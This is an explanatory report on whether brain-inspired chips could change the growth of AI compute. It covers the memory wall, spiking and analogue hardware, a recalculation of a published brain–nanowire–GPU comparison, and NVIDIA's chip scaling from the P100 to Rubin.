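# Hardware scaling trends and whether brain-inspired chips could change the growth of AI compute

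## What AI compute is and what makes hardware brain-inspired

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers do to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all of it happens on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which are clocked digital chips that keep most of their memory separate from their arithmetic units. Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, hardware borrows features of nervous systems, such as placing memory where computation happens or sending signals only when something changes. *Spike-based neuromorphic computing* (Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "neuromorphic" to Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, whose analogue circuits of the 1980s imitated neurons and synapses. Forecasts of AI progress rely on forecasts of compute, which mostly assume that conventional chips will keep supplying it.

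### FLOP, training and inference

The usual unit of AI compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. Computers store these numbers as a few digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second.

A neural network consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) counts each multiply-add as two operations. A language model that uses all its weights therefore needs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes.

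Training sets the weights. The computer runs the model on examples, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight a little. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the usual count for training is six FLOP per weight per token. Training a model of 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need almost six months.

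Inference means running the finished model. One query occupies at most a handful of GPUs for a few seconds, as Lemieux and Overton point out, whereas the largest training runs occupy tens of thousands for months. But hundreds of millions of people send queries, and each autonomous AI agent sends many more than a person does, so inference can use far more compute in total than training did.

Forecasters care about these totals because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add weights, data and compute. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) write that developers increased all three at an unprecedented rate because of these laws. Compute is also easier to forecast than new ideas, because forecasters can estimate how many chips factories will ship and how fast each will run. Predicting capability from compute is less reliable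 than estimating compute itself, because a model's error on text is weak evidence of which jobs it can do, and better algorithms get more out of the same FLOP.

### One weight's trip through a GPU

When a language model runs on an NVIDIA H100 or B200, two widely used data-centre GPUs, each weight is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes the weight's route from there. The GPU copies the weight into the L2 cache, a smaller and faster memory on the processor, and then into one of the hundred or more multiprocessors that do the calculations. Inside the multiprocessor, the weight reaches a tensor core, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers. The tensor core multiplies the weight by an activation, a value produced by the previous layer, and adds the product to a running sum. The finished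 sum travels back out and, after a simple non-linear function, becomes an input to the next layer.

During inference, the weight doesn't change, so the GPU discards its copy and fetches the weight again from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the next token. During training, the GPU has to write the updated weight back to HBM.

Fetching a weight from memory takes more energy than the arithmetic done with it. Lemieux and Overton give energy figures for chips made in a 7-nanometre process. Fetching 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes 350 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Those 64 bits hold four 16-bit weights, so fetching each weight takes about 88 pJ. Multiplying it takes 0.21 pJ, and adding the product to a 32-bit sum takes 0.38 pJ. If the chip uses the weight once, fetching it takes about 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

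Other estimates are broadly similar but don't agree closely. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses another group's measurements for the H100, which are 11.68 pJ per bit from HBM, or 187 pJ per 16-bit weight, and 0.52 pJ per FLOP. *RPU* (2026), a design study for an inference chip, gives 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, a later generation of memory, or 55 pJ per weight. Fetching a weight therefore takes about 50 to 180 times as much energy as the two FLOP it needs for one token.

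That ratio assumes each fetched value is used only once, which chip designers work hard to avoid. When a GPU handles many tokens together, one fetch serves all of them, and on the figures just given, the arithmetic matches the fetch at 50 to 180 tokens. Google's accelerator, the TPU, passes data through a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-add units, and *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) puts the reuse of each fetched value at more than 100 times. Narrower number formats also help, because a 4-bit weight has a quarter as many bits to move as a 16-bit one.

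Moving data also takes time. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) timed reads on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A read from the cache inside the multiprocessor took about 32 clock cycles, a read from L2 between about 265 and 502, and a read from main memory 656. A GPU can do other work during these delays, but that doesn't make up for a shortage of bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second. Each H800 multiprocessor can do 4,096 16-bit FLOP per cycle, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). The H800 has 114 multiprocessors and a memory that delivers about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so at full clock speed it can do about 400 FLOP for every byte that arrives. If each 16-bit weight is used only once, it involves only one FLOP per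 byte, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

Language models come close to this worst case when they generate text. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt at once, and decode, in which it generates one token after another. Prefill resembles training and is usually limited by arithmetic, while decode is limited by memory because the chips must read the weights again for every new token. For Llama-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, *LIMINAL* (2025) estimates that systems with HBM3e can generate at most about 750 tokens per second for each user, however many FLOP/s the chips offer.

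Engineers call this cost of moving data the von Neumann bottleneck, after the stored-program design in which instructions and data share one path to the processor. It is also commonly called the "memory wall", a term William Wulf and Sally McKee coined in 1995. In their argument, as retold by Gholami and colleagues, a processor does one operation per cycle and finds four out of five values in its cache. If the fifth takes more than five cycles to arrive from main memory, memory limits the processor's speed, and faster arithmetic doesn't help. The gap between processor and memory speed has since widened. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit FLOP/s of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, by Ma and Patterson's count.

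The memory wall limits some AI workloads much more than others, although neuromorphic papers often treat it as though it governed all of them. Liu and colleagues broke down the energy a B200 uses for one large matrix multiplication, the kind of operation that dominates training and prefill. Data movement used 17.9 per cent of the energy, including 3.8 percentage points for reads from main memory. Eliminating all of this movement would improve energy efficiency by a factor of about 1.2. The count leaves out movement inside the multiprocessors, so the true share is higher, but the contrast with decode is still clear. Hardware that avoids moving data from memory would help a chatbot serving a few users much more than it would help a training run.

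A chip that keeps its weights next to the arithmetic also needs enough memory there to hold them. The AI chip makers Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling very large chips with fast on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson report that language models became too large for this memory and that both companies later had to add external memory. Any brain-inspired design that stores its weights where it computes faces the same capacity problem.

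### How a neuron fires, and how chips copy it

The brain has no separate memory and runs on about 20 watts, while a single data-centre GPU draws 300 to 700. Gebregiorgis and colleagues describe how its neurons and synapses work. A neuron at rest holds a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. Signals from other neurons arrive at synapses, the junctions between cells, and push the voltage up or down. If it crosses a threshold of about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, the voltage shoots up to about +40, and this spike runs along the cell's output fibre to the next synapses. Otherwise, there is no spike and the voltage drifts back to rest. Synapses differ in strength and change with use, which is how the brain learns. A synapse thus acts as a weight that is stored and applied in the same place.

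Chips usually copy a simplified version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. At each time step it updates one number, v:

v(t+1) = λ·v(t) + Σ wᵢ·sᵢ(t)

Here sᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that synapse, and λ, a little below 1, makes old input fade. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and v returns to zero. With λ = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a weight of 0.4, three input spikes in a row bring v to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, and the neuron fires. If only two spikes arrive, v falls to 0.68 at the next step and the neuron does not fire.

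A network of such units is called a spiking neural network. Because sᵢ is always 0 or 1, no multiplication is needed. The hardware can add the weight of each input that spikes and skip the rest. Event-driven hardware takes advantage of this by using most of its energy only when a signal arrives, so its energy savings depend on how often the neurons stay silent.

A chip can have event-driven signalling without memory in place, or the reverse, but the brain needs both. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) collects estimates that the grey matter of the human cortex uses about 1.67 watts for communication and about 0.05 watts for computation. Even in the brain, then, moving signals takes far more power than processing them, and sparse spikes limit how much power is needed.

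### Three families of hardware

Digital spiking chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, build neurons from ordinary transistors. Their memory is spread across the chip in small blocks, each beside the circuits that use it, and spikes travel as short digital messages that carry an address. This family is the closest to commercial use because chip factories can make it with standard processes. Katti and colleagues consider software the main obstacle, because spiking networks are hard to train, the tools are immature, and few large workloads suit spikes. Most neuromorphic processors still use weights trained on a GPU.

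Analogue memory arrays do arithmetic inside the memory, an approach known as in-memory computing. Each weight is stored as the electrical conductance G of a tiny device, often a memristor, whose resistance depends on past signals. The devices sit where the rows and columns of a grid cross. A voltage V on a row drives a current G·V through each device in that row, and the currents in each column add up to Σ GᵢVᵢ. An ideal array of N² devices can pass N inputs through an N-by-N table of weights in one step, while a digital processor needs N² multiply-adds. In real devices, conductance varies and drifts, and converting between analogue and digital signals takes extra energy.

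Self-assembled nanowire networks depart furthest from ordinary chipmaking. Researchers put a drop of liquid containing tiny wires onto an insulating surface, where the wires settle at random, so no two devices are alike. The junctions where wires cross pass signals on and change with use. Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, expect self-assembly to make production cheap, but they knew of no way to train such a network using only the changes at its junctions. Experimenters mostly use the network as a fixed "reservoir" that transforms signals inside a larger algorithm.

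### What "neuromorphic" means here

Researchers use the word "neuromorphic" loosely. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) defines neuromorphic computing broadly, as a brain-inspired approach to hardware and algorithms that efficiently realises neural networks. Yet its timeline of neuromorphic systems omits IBM's NorthPole because neurons are not the chip's core computing units. Katti and colleagues include HERMES, an IBM chip built from analogue arrays, while Rager and Webster use nanowire networks to represent the whole field when comparing it with a GPU. A figure for "neuromorphic hardware" can therefore describe either a commercial product or a laboratory sample that no one can yet train.

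Below, "brain-inspired" and "neuromorphic" both refer to all three families, and each figure is labelled with its family. NorthPole counts as brain-inspired but not as a spiking chip. A GPU with memory stacked closer to it is still conventional, because memory and arithmetic remain on separate dies. A GPU that simulates a spiking network is also conventional. The boundary matters because designers of conventional chips can use the same ideas, and Kudithipudi and colleagues concede that ordinary top-down engineering could reach the same optimisations.

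### The question in measurable form

Rager and Webster raise the obvious objection to their concern, that neuromorphic hardware is developing too slowly to matter and that other developments will determine the course of AI first. They reply that they know of no published assessment of this and would welcome one. Such an assessment would need to estimate whether brain-inspired hardware would change the growth rate of useful AI compute, by how much, and when.

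"Useful" means work on models that people actually want to train or run, at equal quality of output. A spike is not equivalent to a FLOP, and a chip that performs efficient operations on a task nobody needs adds no useful compute. "Growth rate" means the factor by which useful compute rises each year, and a better kind of chip may raise it only temporarily. A tenfold gain that spreads through all AI work over five years multiplies the annual growth factor by about 1.6 during those years. Growth then returns to its old rate, from a higher level, unless the new devices also keep improving faster than the old ones. If the gain applies to only part of the work, such as decode, the total rises less. Timing matters as much as size, because a gain that arrives after the forecast period doesn't change the forecast.

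## Choosing a measure: node density, signal rate and computational activity

Judging whether brain-inspired hardware could change the growth of AI compute requires a measure that applies to both GPUs and brains. Rager and Webster compare devices by counting nodes, the parts that change state or send signals. These are transistors in a GPU, neurons in a brain and wire junctions in a nanowire network. Node density is the number of nodes per square millimetre of chip or cubic millimetre of tissue. Signal rate is how often a node can change state or send a signal, in hertz (Hz, times per second). Multiplying density by rate gives computational activity, the maximum possible number of state changes per second per unit of area or volume.

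Their table covers the human brain, a network of silver nanowires and NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU one generation older than the H100.

| Measure | Human brain | Nanowire network | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node density | 2.3 × 10⁵ per mm³ | 10⁷ per mm² | 6.6 × 10⁷ per mm² |
| Maximum signal rate | 338 Hz | 10⁹ Hz | 1.6 × 10⁹ Hz |
| Computational activity | 7.7 × 10⁸ Hz per mm³ | 10¹⁶ Hz per mm² | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ Hz per mm² |
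| Number of nodes | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 5.42 × 10¹⁰ |
| Connections per node | 7,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Energy per FLOP | 10⁻¹³ J | 10⁻¹⁴ J | 10⁻¹² J |

On these figures, a nanowire network has about a tenth of the A100's activity per square millimetre and uses a hundredth of the energy per operation. Rager and Webster conclude that neuromorphic hardware is already roughly as physically scalable as modern GPUs, and that nanowire networks could scale up easily once someone learns to train them. Several of the figures don't hold up when checked, and the conclusion depends on one of the weakest.

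### Redoing the arithmetic

The A100's entries are consistent. Its density times its rate gives 1.06 × 10¹⁷, and its transistor count divided by its density gives a chip area of about 820 mm². The nanowire entries also multiply correctly and imply a device area of 16 mm².

The brain's entry is wrong, because multiplying 2.3 × 10⁵ by 338 gives 7.8 × 10⁷, about a tenth of the printed value. The digits almost match, so this looks like an error in the exponent. The units are a bigger problem. The brain's figure is per cubic millimetre and the chips' figures are per square millimetre, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a meaningful ratio.

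In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster handle this by raising the brain's density to the power of two-thirds. If n neurons filled a cubic millimetre in a regular grid, each edge would hold n^(1/3) neurons and each flat layer n^(2/3). With n = 2.3 × 10⁵, an edge holds about 61 neurons and a layer about 3,750. At 338 Hz, that layer has an activity of 1.3 × 10⁶ Hz per mm², and the A100's figure is about 8 × 10¹⁰ times higher.

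This conversion counts only one layer of cells, about 16 micrometres thick. Transistors do lie in a single layer, but the brain fits so much into a skull partly by using depth, so it makes more sense to count every neuron beneath a square millimetre of cortical surface. For the owl monkey, *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* gives an average of 106,227, with about 50,000 in the primary motor area and 158,554 in the primary visual area. The average is 28 times the converted figure and reduces the A100's lead to a factor of about 3 × 10⁹.

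### Density and rate in real brains

Neither of the two inputs used for the brain is typical of a human brain. The density of 230,000 neurons per mm³ comes from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, where neurons are unusually close together. The human brain averages about 64,000 per mm³, based on 86 billion neurons (*The uniqueness of the human brain*) and a volume of about 1,350 cm³ (*Human Brain/Cloud Interface*). Human cortex can be sparser still. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped about a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex. According to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, it contained about 16,000 neurons, a fourteenth of the density in the table.

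The 338 Hz rate comes from Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*. They injected current into 92 neurons in slices of cortex from 24 surgical patients, 22 of whom had epilepsy. They raised the current in half-second steps until the spikes became too small to count. The cells' top rates averaged 338 Hz and ranged from 191 to 641 Hz.

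All 92 were fast-spiking neurons, a type that inhibits other cells. Wang and colleagues put this type at a third to 40 per cent of inhibitory neurons in the cortex, and *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain* puts inhibitory neurons at 15 to 20 per cent of all cortical neurons in mice. If human proportions are similar, 338 Hz applies to 5 to 8 per cent of cortical neurons.

Most other neurons are much slower. In *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, researchers applied electrical pulses to brain slices from young epilepsy patients. The principal neurons, which carry excitatory signals, responded reliably to 20 pulses per second but not to 50 or 100. If their maximum rate is between 20 and 50 Hz, and the rest of the cortex is similar, the average maximum across all cortical neurons is roughly 35 to 75 Hz.

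Neurons seldom approach even that maximum rate. Most are silent most of the time, so an average rate describes a brain's normal operation better than a maximum does. Using an illustrative average of 1 Hz lowers the estimate of the brain's activity by a factor of 338. However, applying an average only to the brain would be unfair, because a GPU's transistors don't all switch on every clock cycle either.

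### Neurons or synapses

The choice of node matters even more than the choice of rate. *Neuromorphic Atomic Switch Networks* (Avizienis, Sillin and colleagues, 2012) describes the junctions in a silver nanowire network as "inorganic synapses". Rager and Webster are therefore counting something like synapses in the nanowire network but whole neurons in the brain.

The brain has a far lower node density than the A100 GPU if only neurons count as nodes. Counting synapses as well would multiply the brain's node count by about 7,000. Each square millimetre of cortex would then have about 7.4 × 10⁸ nodes beneath it, 11 times as many as the A100 has transistors in the same area.

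The synapse count is uncertain. Multiplying the table's neuron density by 7,000 gives 1.6 × 10⁹ synapses per mm³, but the human sample held about 150 million, and *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* gives about 1 billion for mouse cortex. The result also depends on whether the two-thirds conversion is applied before or after multiplying by 7,000. Converting first gives 26 million synapses per mm², while multiplying first gives 1.4 million.

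The next table compares each result with the A100's 1.06 × 10¹⁷ Hz per mm² to show how much the comparison changes. Every row except the first uses the owl monkey's neuron count.

| What counts as a node | Rate | Brain activity per mm² | A100's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one layer | 338 Hz | 1.3 × 10⁶ Hz | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| All neurons beneath the surface | 338 Hz | 3.6 × 10⁷ Hz | 3 × 10⁹ |
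| All neurons beneath the surface | 1 Hz | 1.1 × 10⁵ Hz | 10¹² |
| All synapses beneath the surface | 338 Hz | 2.5 × 10¹¹ Hz | 4 × 10⁵ |
| All synapses beneath the surface | 1 Hz | 7.4 × 10⁸ Hz | 1.4 × 10⁸ |

The A100's lead varies by a factor of more than two million, although neither the brain nor the chip has changed.

### How fast nanowire networks have run

The claim that nanowire networks rival GPUs depends on a signal rate of 10⁹ Hz, and Rager and Webster do not explain how they arrived at that figure. A single junction can switch about that fast. Experimenters have switched silver-iodide junctions with pulses of 500 picoseconds, so one pulse to turn a junction on and another to turn it off would take a nanosecond. But these were single junctions made from a different compound, and a network of millions may behave differently.

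The density of 10⁷ junctions per mm² matches what Avizienis and colleagues estimated from electron-microscope images of the network they built. They tested the network's response to changing signals by applying a voltage that oscillated at 10 Hz. Under a steady voltage, its current kept fluctuating over periods from seconds to hours. At 10 Hz, the network's activity is 10⁸ Hz per mm², a hundred-millionth of the figure in the table and about a billionth of the A100's.

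Driving such a network faster might not help. In *In-materio Reservoir Working at Low Frequencies in a Ag2S-island Network*, Nakajima, Minegishi and colleagues studied a related device made of silver-sulphide islands. Its useful response comes from silver ions drifting through the material and appears especially at low frequencies. If the signal changes too quickly, the ions may not have time to move, and the network would lose this response.

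The table's energy figure also conflicts with the high rate. Rager and Webster derived it from input pulses of 10 milliseconds, and a device can receive at most 100 of those per second. They divided the energy of a pulse by the number of junctions, counting each junction as one operation. At 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation and 10¹⁶ operations per second, a square millimetre would draw 100 watts, whereas an A100 drawing 300 watts uses about 0.4 watts per mm². The speed and energy in the table therefore cannot describe the same device under the same conditions. This doesn't rule out a fast network, because shorter pulses would probably need less energy.

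The evidence from whole networks therefore doesn't support the conclusion that nanowires already scale about as well as GPUs. At most, individual junctions could someday make such scaling possible.

### Why activity is not ability

Even with perfect measurements of every node and signal rate, computational activity would be a poor guide to what a device can accomplish, because the useful work done per state change varies.

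The A100 shows how loose the connection is. At 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP, a 300-watt chip does about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If each of its 54.2 billion transistors changed state 1.6 × 10⁹ times per second, there would be 8.7 × 10¹⁹ state changes per second, or about 290,000 per FLOP. Each multiplication involves many transistors, and many others store data, carry it across the chip or sit idle.

Counting a neuron's spike and a transistor's switch as one state change each also hides how much larger an event the spike is. A spike reaches thousands of synapses, each of which applies its own weight, while a logic gate in the table passes its output to about four other gates.

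Activity also doesn't measure how well a chip suits its task. A GPU has the same activity whether its arithmetic units are idle, waiting for weights, or processing many tokens at once. A forecaster who relied on activity would miss the memory wall, which is one of the main problems brain-inspired chips are meant to relieve.

### Checking the energy figures

Energy per operation comes closer to what a forecast needs. For the brain, Rager and Webster give this formula in their appendix:

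energy per FLOP = power ÷ (synapses × firing rate × FLOP per synaptic operation)

The brain uses about 20 watts. Its 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons have 7,000 connections each, which makes 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. The appendix counts each synaptic operation, the update that one spike causes at one synapse, as 10 FLOP. It doesn't give the firing rate, but at 1 Hz the brain would use 20 ÷ (6 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 10), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, joules per FLOP.

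The printed value is 10⁻¹³ joules, about 30 times higher. The formula gives this value only if each synapse receives one spike every 30 seconds. Leaving out the factor of 10 and assuming one spike every three seconds would also produce it. Without the firing rate, readers can't tell which assumption, if either, was used. The table's maximum of 338 Hz would give 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so the energy and activity figures must be based on very different firing rates.

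In the printed table, nanowires use a tenth of the brain's energy per FLOP. After the correction to 1 Hz, the brain uses about a third of the nanowires' energy per FLOP and about a three-hundredth of the A100's.

The new result is also sensitive to its assumptions. Varying the firing rate from 0.1 to 10 Hz and the conversion from 1 to 10 FLOP changes it from 3 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, a thousandfold range. The synapse count may also be too high. Only 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex. If the others have far fewer connections, the total is nearer 1.1 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and the energy per FLOP rises more than fivefold.

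The figures for both kinds of hardware need similar caution. The nanowire calculation assumes that every junction does useful work and leaves out the energy used by the equipment that creates the pulses and reads the output. Rager and Webster expect measurements of networks under repeated pulses to give a more comparable value. The GPU's 10⁻¹² joules is reasonable when the chip reuses its data heavily. If it fetches each weight to process only one token, the memory figures given earlier for newer GPUs imply about 30 to 90 times as much energy per FLOP.

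### How many FLOP a synaptic operation is worth

Rager and Webster estimate that one synaptic operation replaces 10 FLOP. They base this on a single comparison by López-Randulfe and colleagues, who counted the operations that a spiking network and a conventional convolutional network needed to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of small images. Rager and Webster warn that other tasks could give a different number.

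A simple calculation shows why it would vary. Suppose an engineer converts a conventional network into a spiking one and keeps all the connections. The conventional network uses two FLOP per connection. The spiking network performs one synaptic operation whenever a spike crosses a connection. If each neuron sends s spikes per image on average, then:

FLOP replaced by one synaptic operation = 2 ÷ s

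A ratio of 10 corresponds to 0.2 spikes per neuron for each image. The ratio is 2 with one spike per neuron and 0.5 with four. At 0.5, the spiking network would need more operations than the conventional one. The ratio measures how rarely the network's neurons spike on a particular task and isn't a property of synapses or of the hardware.

It is easy to build a network that recognizes handwritten digits with few spikes, because the images are small and mostly blank and there are only ten possible answers. A language model selects from tens of thousands of tokens, and representing its internal values accurately may take many more spikes. Applying the digit ratio to a language model would therefore be a guess, and applying it to the brain would be even more speculative because the brain is not a converted convolutional network.

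The conversion can also be defined as the work a conventional computer does to simulate the spiking network. Simulating a spike at one synapse means adding one weight to a running total, which takes about one FLOP, plus the work of updating each neuron over time. The digit ratio instead measures the work needed to get the same answer by conventional means, which is closer to what a buyer of AI compute cares about. The two definitions differ by a factor of 10 in this case, and either could apply when a paper reports energy per synaptic operation without naming a task.

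### What a forecast should measure

A forecast needs the energy and cost of completing a fixed task at equal quality. For inference, the task could be generating a million tokens with a model that reaches a given score on a test. For training, it could be producing a model with a given prediction error. This measure avoids the argument over nodes because it doesn't require converting between spikes and FLOPs.

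Equal quality matters because a device with more efficient operations may need more of them. If a spiking chip uses a tenth of a GPU's energy per operation, but its network needs three times as many operations to match the GPU's accuracy, it reduces total energy use by a factor of 3.3. If the network can't match that accuracy, the two chips' energy use can't be compared at equal quality for that task.

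The measurement should also cover the whole system, including external memory, conversion between analogue and digital signals, and any ordinary processor that assists the chip. The GPU should run as a competent operator would run it. A data centre would group many requests together, so testing the GPU on one request at a time makes almost any rival look better than it would in practice.

Energy use is an incomplete measure because buyers also pay for the hardware. In an invented but plausible example, a GPU system costs $30,000, lasts four years and generates 1,000 tokens per second at one joule each. The hardware costs about 24 cents per million tokens, and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 3 cents. A rival with the same price and speed but a tenth of the energy use would cut the total cost by about 9 per cent. The energy saving would be far more valuable to a company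 that could afford more chips but had no power to run them, because it could generate ten times as many tokens from the same power supply. A forecast must therefore state whether money or electricity limits growth.

Node density, signal rate and activity remain useful for narrower questions. Density shows how much space a model needs. At one weight per junction, a model of 100 billion weights would need 10,000 mm² of nanowire network, about the area of twelve A100 chips, even if engineers could control every junction. Signal rate limits how quickly a device can complete steps that must happen in order. A neuron firing at 338 Hz takes about three milliseconds between spikes, while an A100 clock cycle takes 0.6 nanoseconds at the rate in the table.

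Computational activity works best for comparing successive devices of the same kind. Two generations of GPU both use transistors as switches, so a rise in transistor density or clock rate reflects a real change in what manufacturers can build. Even then, a forecaster has to check how much the rise makes users' work faster or cheaper.

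## Tracing the growth of conventional AI chips

From NVIDIA's P100 GPU in 2016 to its H100 in 2022, transistor density multiplied by clock rate grew by about 30 per cent a year, while peak 16-bit FLOP/s grew by about 90 per cent a year. Much of the growth in AI compute therefore came from changes other than higher transistor density and clock rate, and some of those changes can't continue for long.

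### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, proposed that the number would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The law describes the industry's record rather than a law of physics, and it doesn't cover transistor speed.

Dennard scaling explains why chips also became faster for decades without becoming hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published the reasoning in 1974. A chip uses roughly this much power for switching:

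P = N · a · C · V² · f

The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to aNCV²f, where N is the number of transistors, a is the share of them that switch in each clock cycle, C is the capacitance of each (the charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, capacitance falls by the same factor, V² falls by about half, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Each transistor then uses half as much power, but twice as many fit into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

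This ended in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Doing so would have required a lower switching threshold, which makes transistors leak far more current when they are off. At constant voltage, the same shrink with a 1.4 times faster clock would double the heat per square millimetre. Keeping the clock speed the same limits the increase to a factor of about 1.4.

Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock rates and kept adding transistors. Processor clocks climbed from a few megahertz to 3–4 GHz by the early 2000s and have barely moved since, according to Katti and colleagues. Transistor counts rose from over 100 million per processor in the mid-2000s to more than 10 billion in 2020. The extra transistors did little for programs that must do their steps in order, and the speed of these programs on a single core has been almost flat since 2010. Matrix multiplication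 benefited much more, because each number in the result is a separate sum and thousands of arithmetic units can work at once. GPUs have slower clocks than ordinary processors but many more of these units.

### NVIDIA's chips from 2016 to 2026

| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | Chip area (mm²) | Density (millions per mm²) | Clock (GHz) | Density × clock (Hz per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
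| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 610 | 25.1 | 1.48 | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 815 | 25.9 | 1.53 | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 826 | 65.6 | 1.41 | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 814 | 98.3 | about 1.85 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 208 | about 1,600 | about 130 | – | – |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | – | – | – | – |
| Yearly growth, P100 to H100 | | 32% | 5% | 26% | 4% | 30% |

The first three rows use specifications from NVIDIA (2020). The A100's clock rate is 12 per cent lower than the 1.6 GHz in Rager and Webster's table. NVIDIA published preliminary figures for the H100 before it had settled the clock rate. Dividing the peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 132 multiprocessors and 4,096 FLOP per cycle gives about 1.85 GHz.

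Blackwell's transistor count also comes from NVIDIA, but its area does not. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, an unofficial set of slides, estimates that each of Blackwell's two dies (single pieces of silicon) is about 800 mm². Rubin's transistor count comes from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A dash marks a figure without reliable confirmation.

The transistor count rose 22-fold in the ten years from the P100 to Rubin, doubling every 2.2 years, close to the pace of Moore's law. But Blackwell and Rubin each join two dies in one package, so the count per die rose only 11-fold, doubling every 2.9 years.

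NVIDIA added the second die because a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, can expose only a limited area at once. This "reticle limit" is about 858 mm², according to the unofficial slides, and NVIDIA's chips have been close to it since the V100. Blackwell's dies exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. Joining two dies doubles the transistors in a package, but it also needs about twice as much silicon and, at the same activity, twice as much power.

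### Where the extra FLOP/s came from

The V100 shows how much performance can rise with little improvement in the manufacturing process. Its transistor density and clock rate were each only about 3 per cent above the P100's, because its 12-nanometre process resembled the P100's 16-nanometre one. Yet its peak 16-bit rate was 5.9 times higher. The larger die explains a factor of about 1.4, and the remaining factor of about four came from tensor cores, which the V100 introduced.

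An ordinary GPU core needs an instruction for each multiply-add, reads the inputs from a small local store and writes back the result. A tensor core needs one instruction for a whole block of numbers and uses each input in several products before discarding it. One 64-bit matrix instruction on the A100 replaces eight ordinary ones on the V100, and NVIDIA says this reduces instruction fetches, scheduling work and reads from local storage.

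Each new design let a multiprocessor do more of this arithmetic per cycle. A P100 multiprocessor has 64 cores, and NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) explains that each can do two 16-bit operations at once, for a total of 128 multiply-adds per cycle. The V100 raised this to 512, the A100 to 1,024 and the H100 to 2,048. From the P100 to the H100, multiply-adds per multiprocessor per cycle rose 16-fold, the number of multiprocessors 2.4-fold and the clock rate 1.25-fold, which together account for the 47-fold rise in peak FLOP/s. The number of transistors multiplied by the clock rate rose only 6.5-fold, so each transistor contributed about seven times as much arithmetic per cycle.

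The gain was confined to matrix multiplication. Throughput for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, done outside the tensor cores, rose 5.7-fold between the P100 and the H100, from 10.6 to 60 teraFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second). This is close to the 6.5-fold increase that transistor count and clock rate would predict. Computational activity thus tracked general-purpose arithmetic quite well but did not capture the specialisation that mattered for AI.

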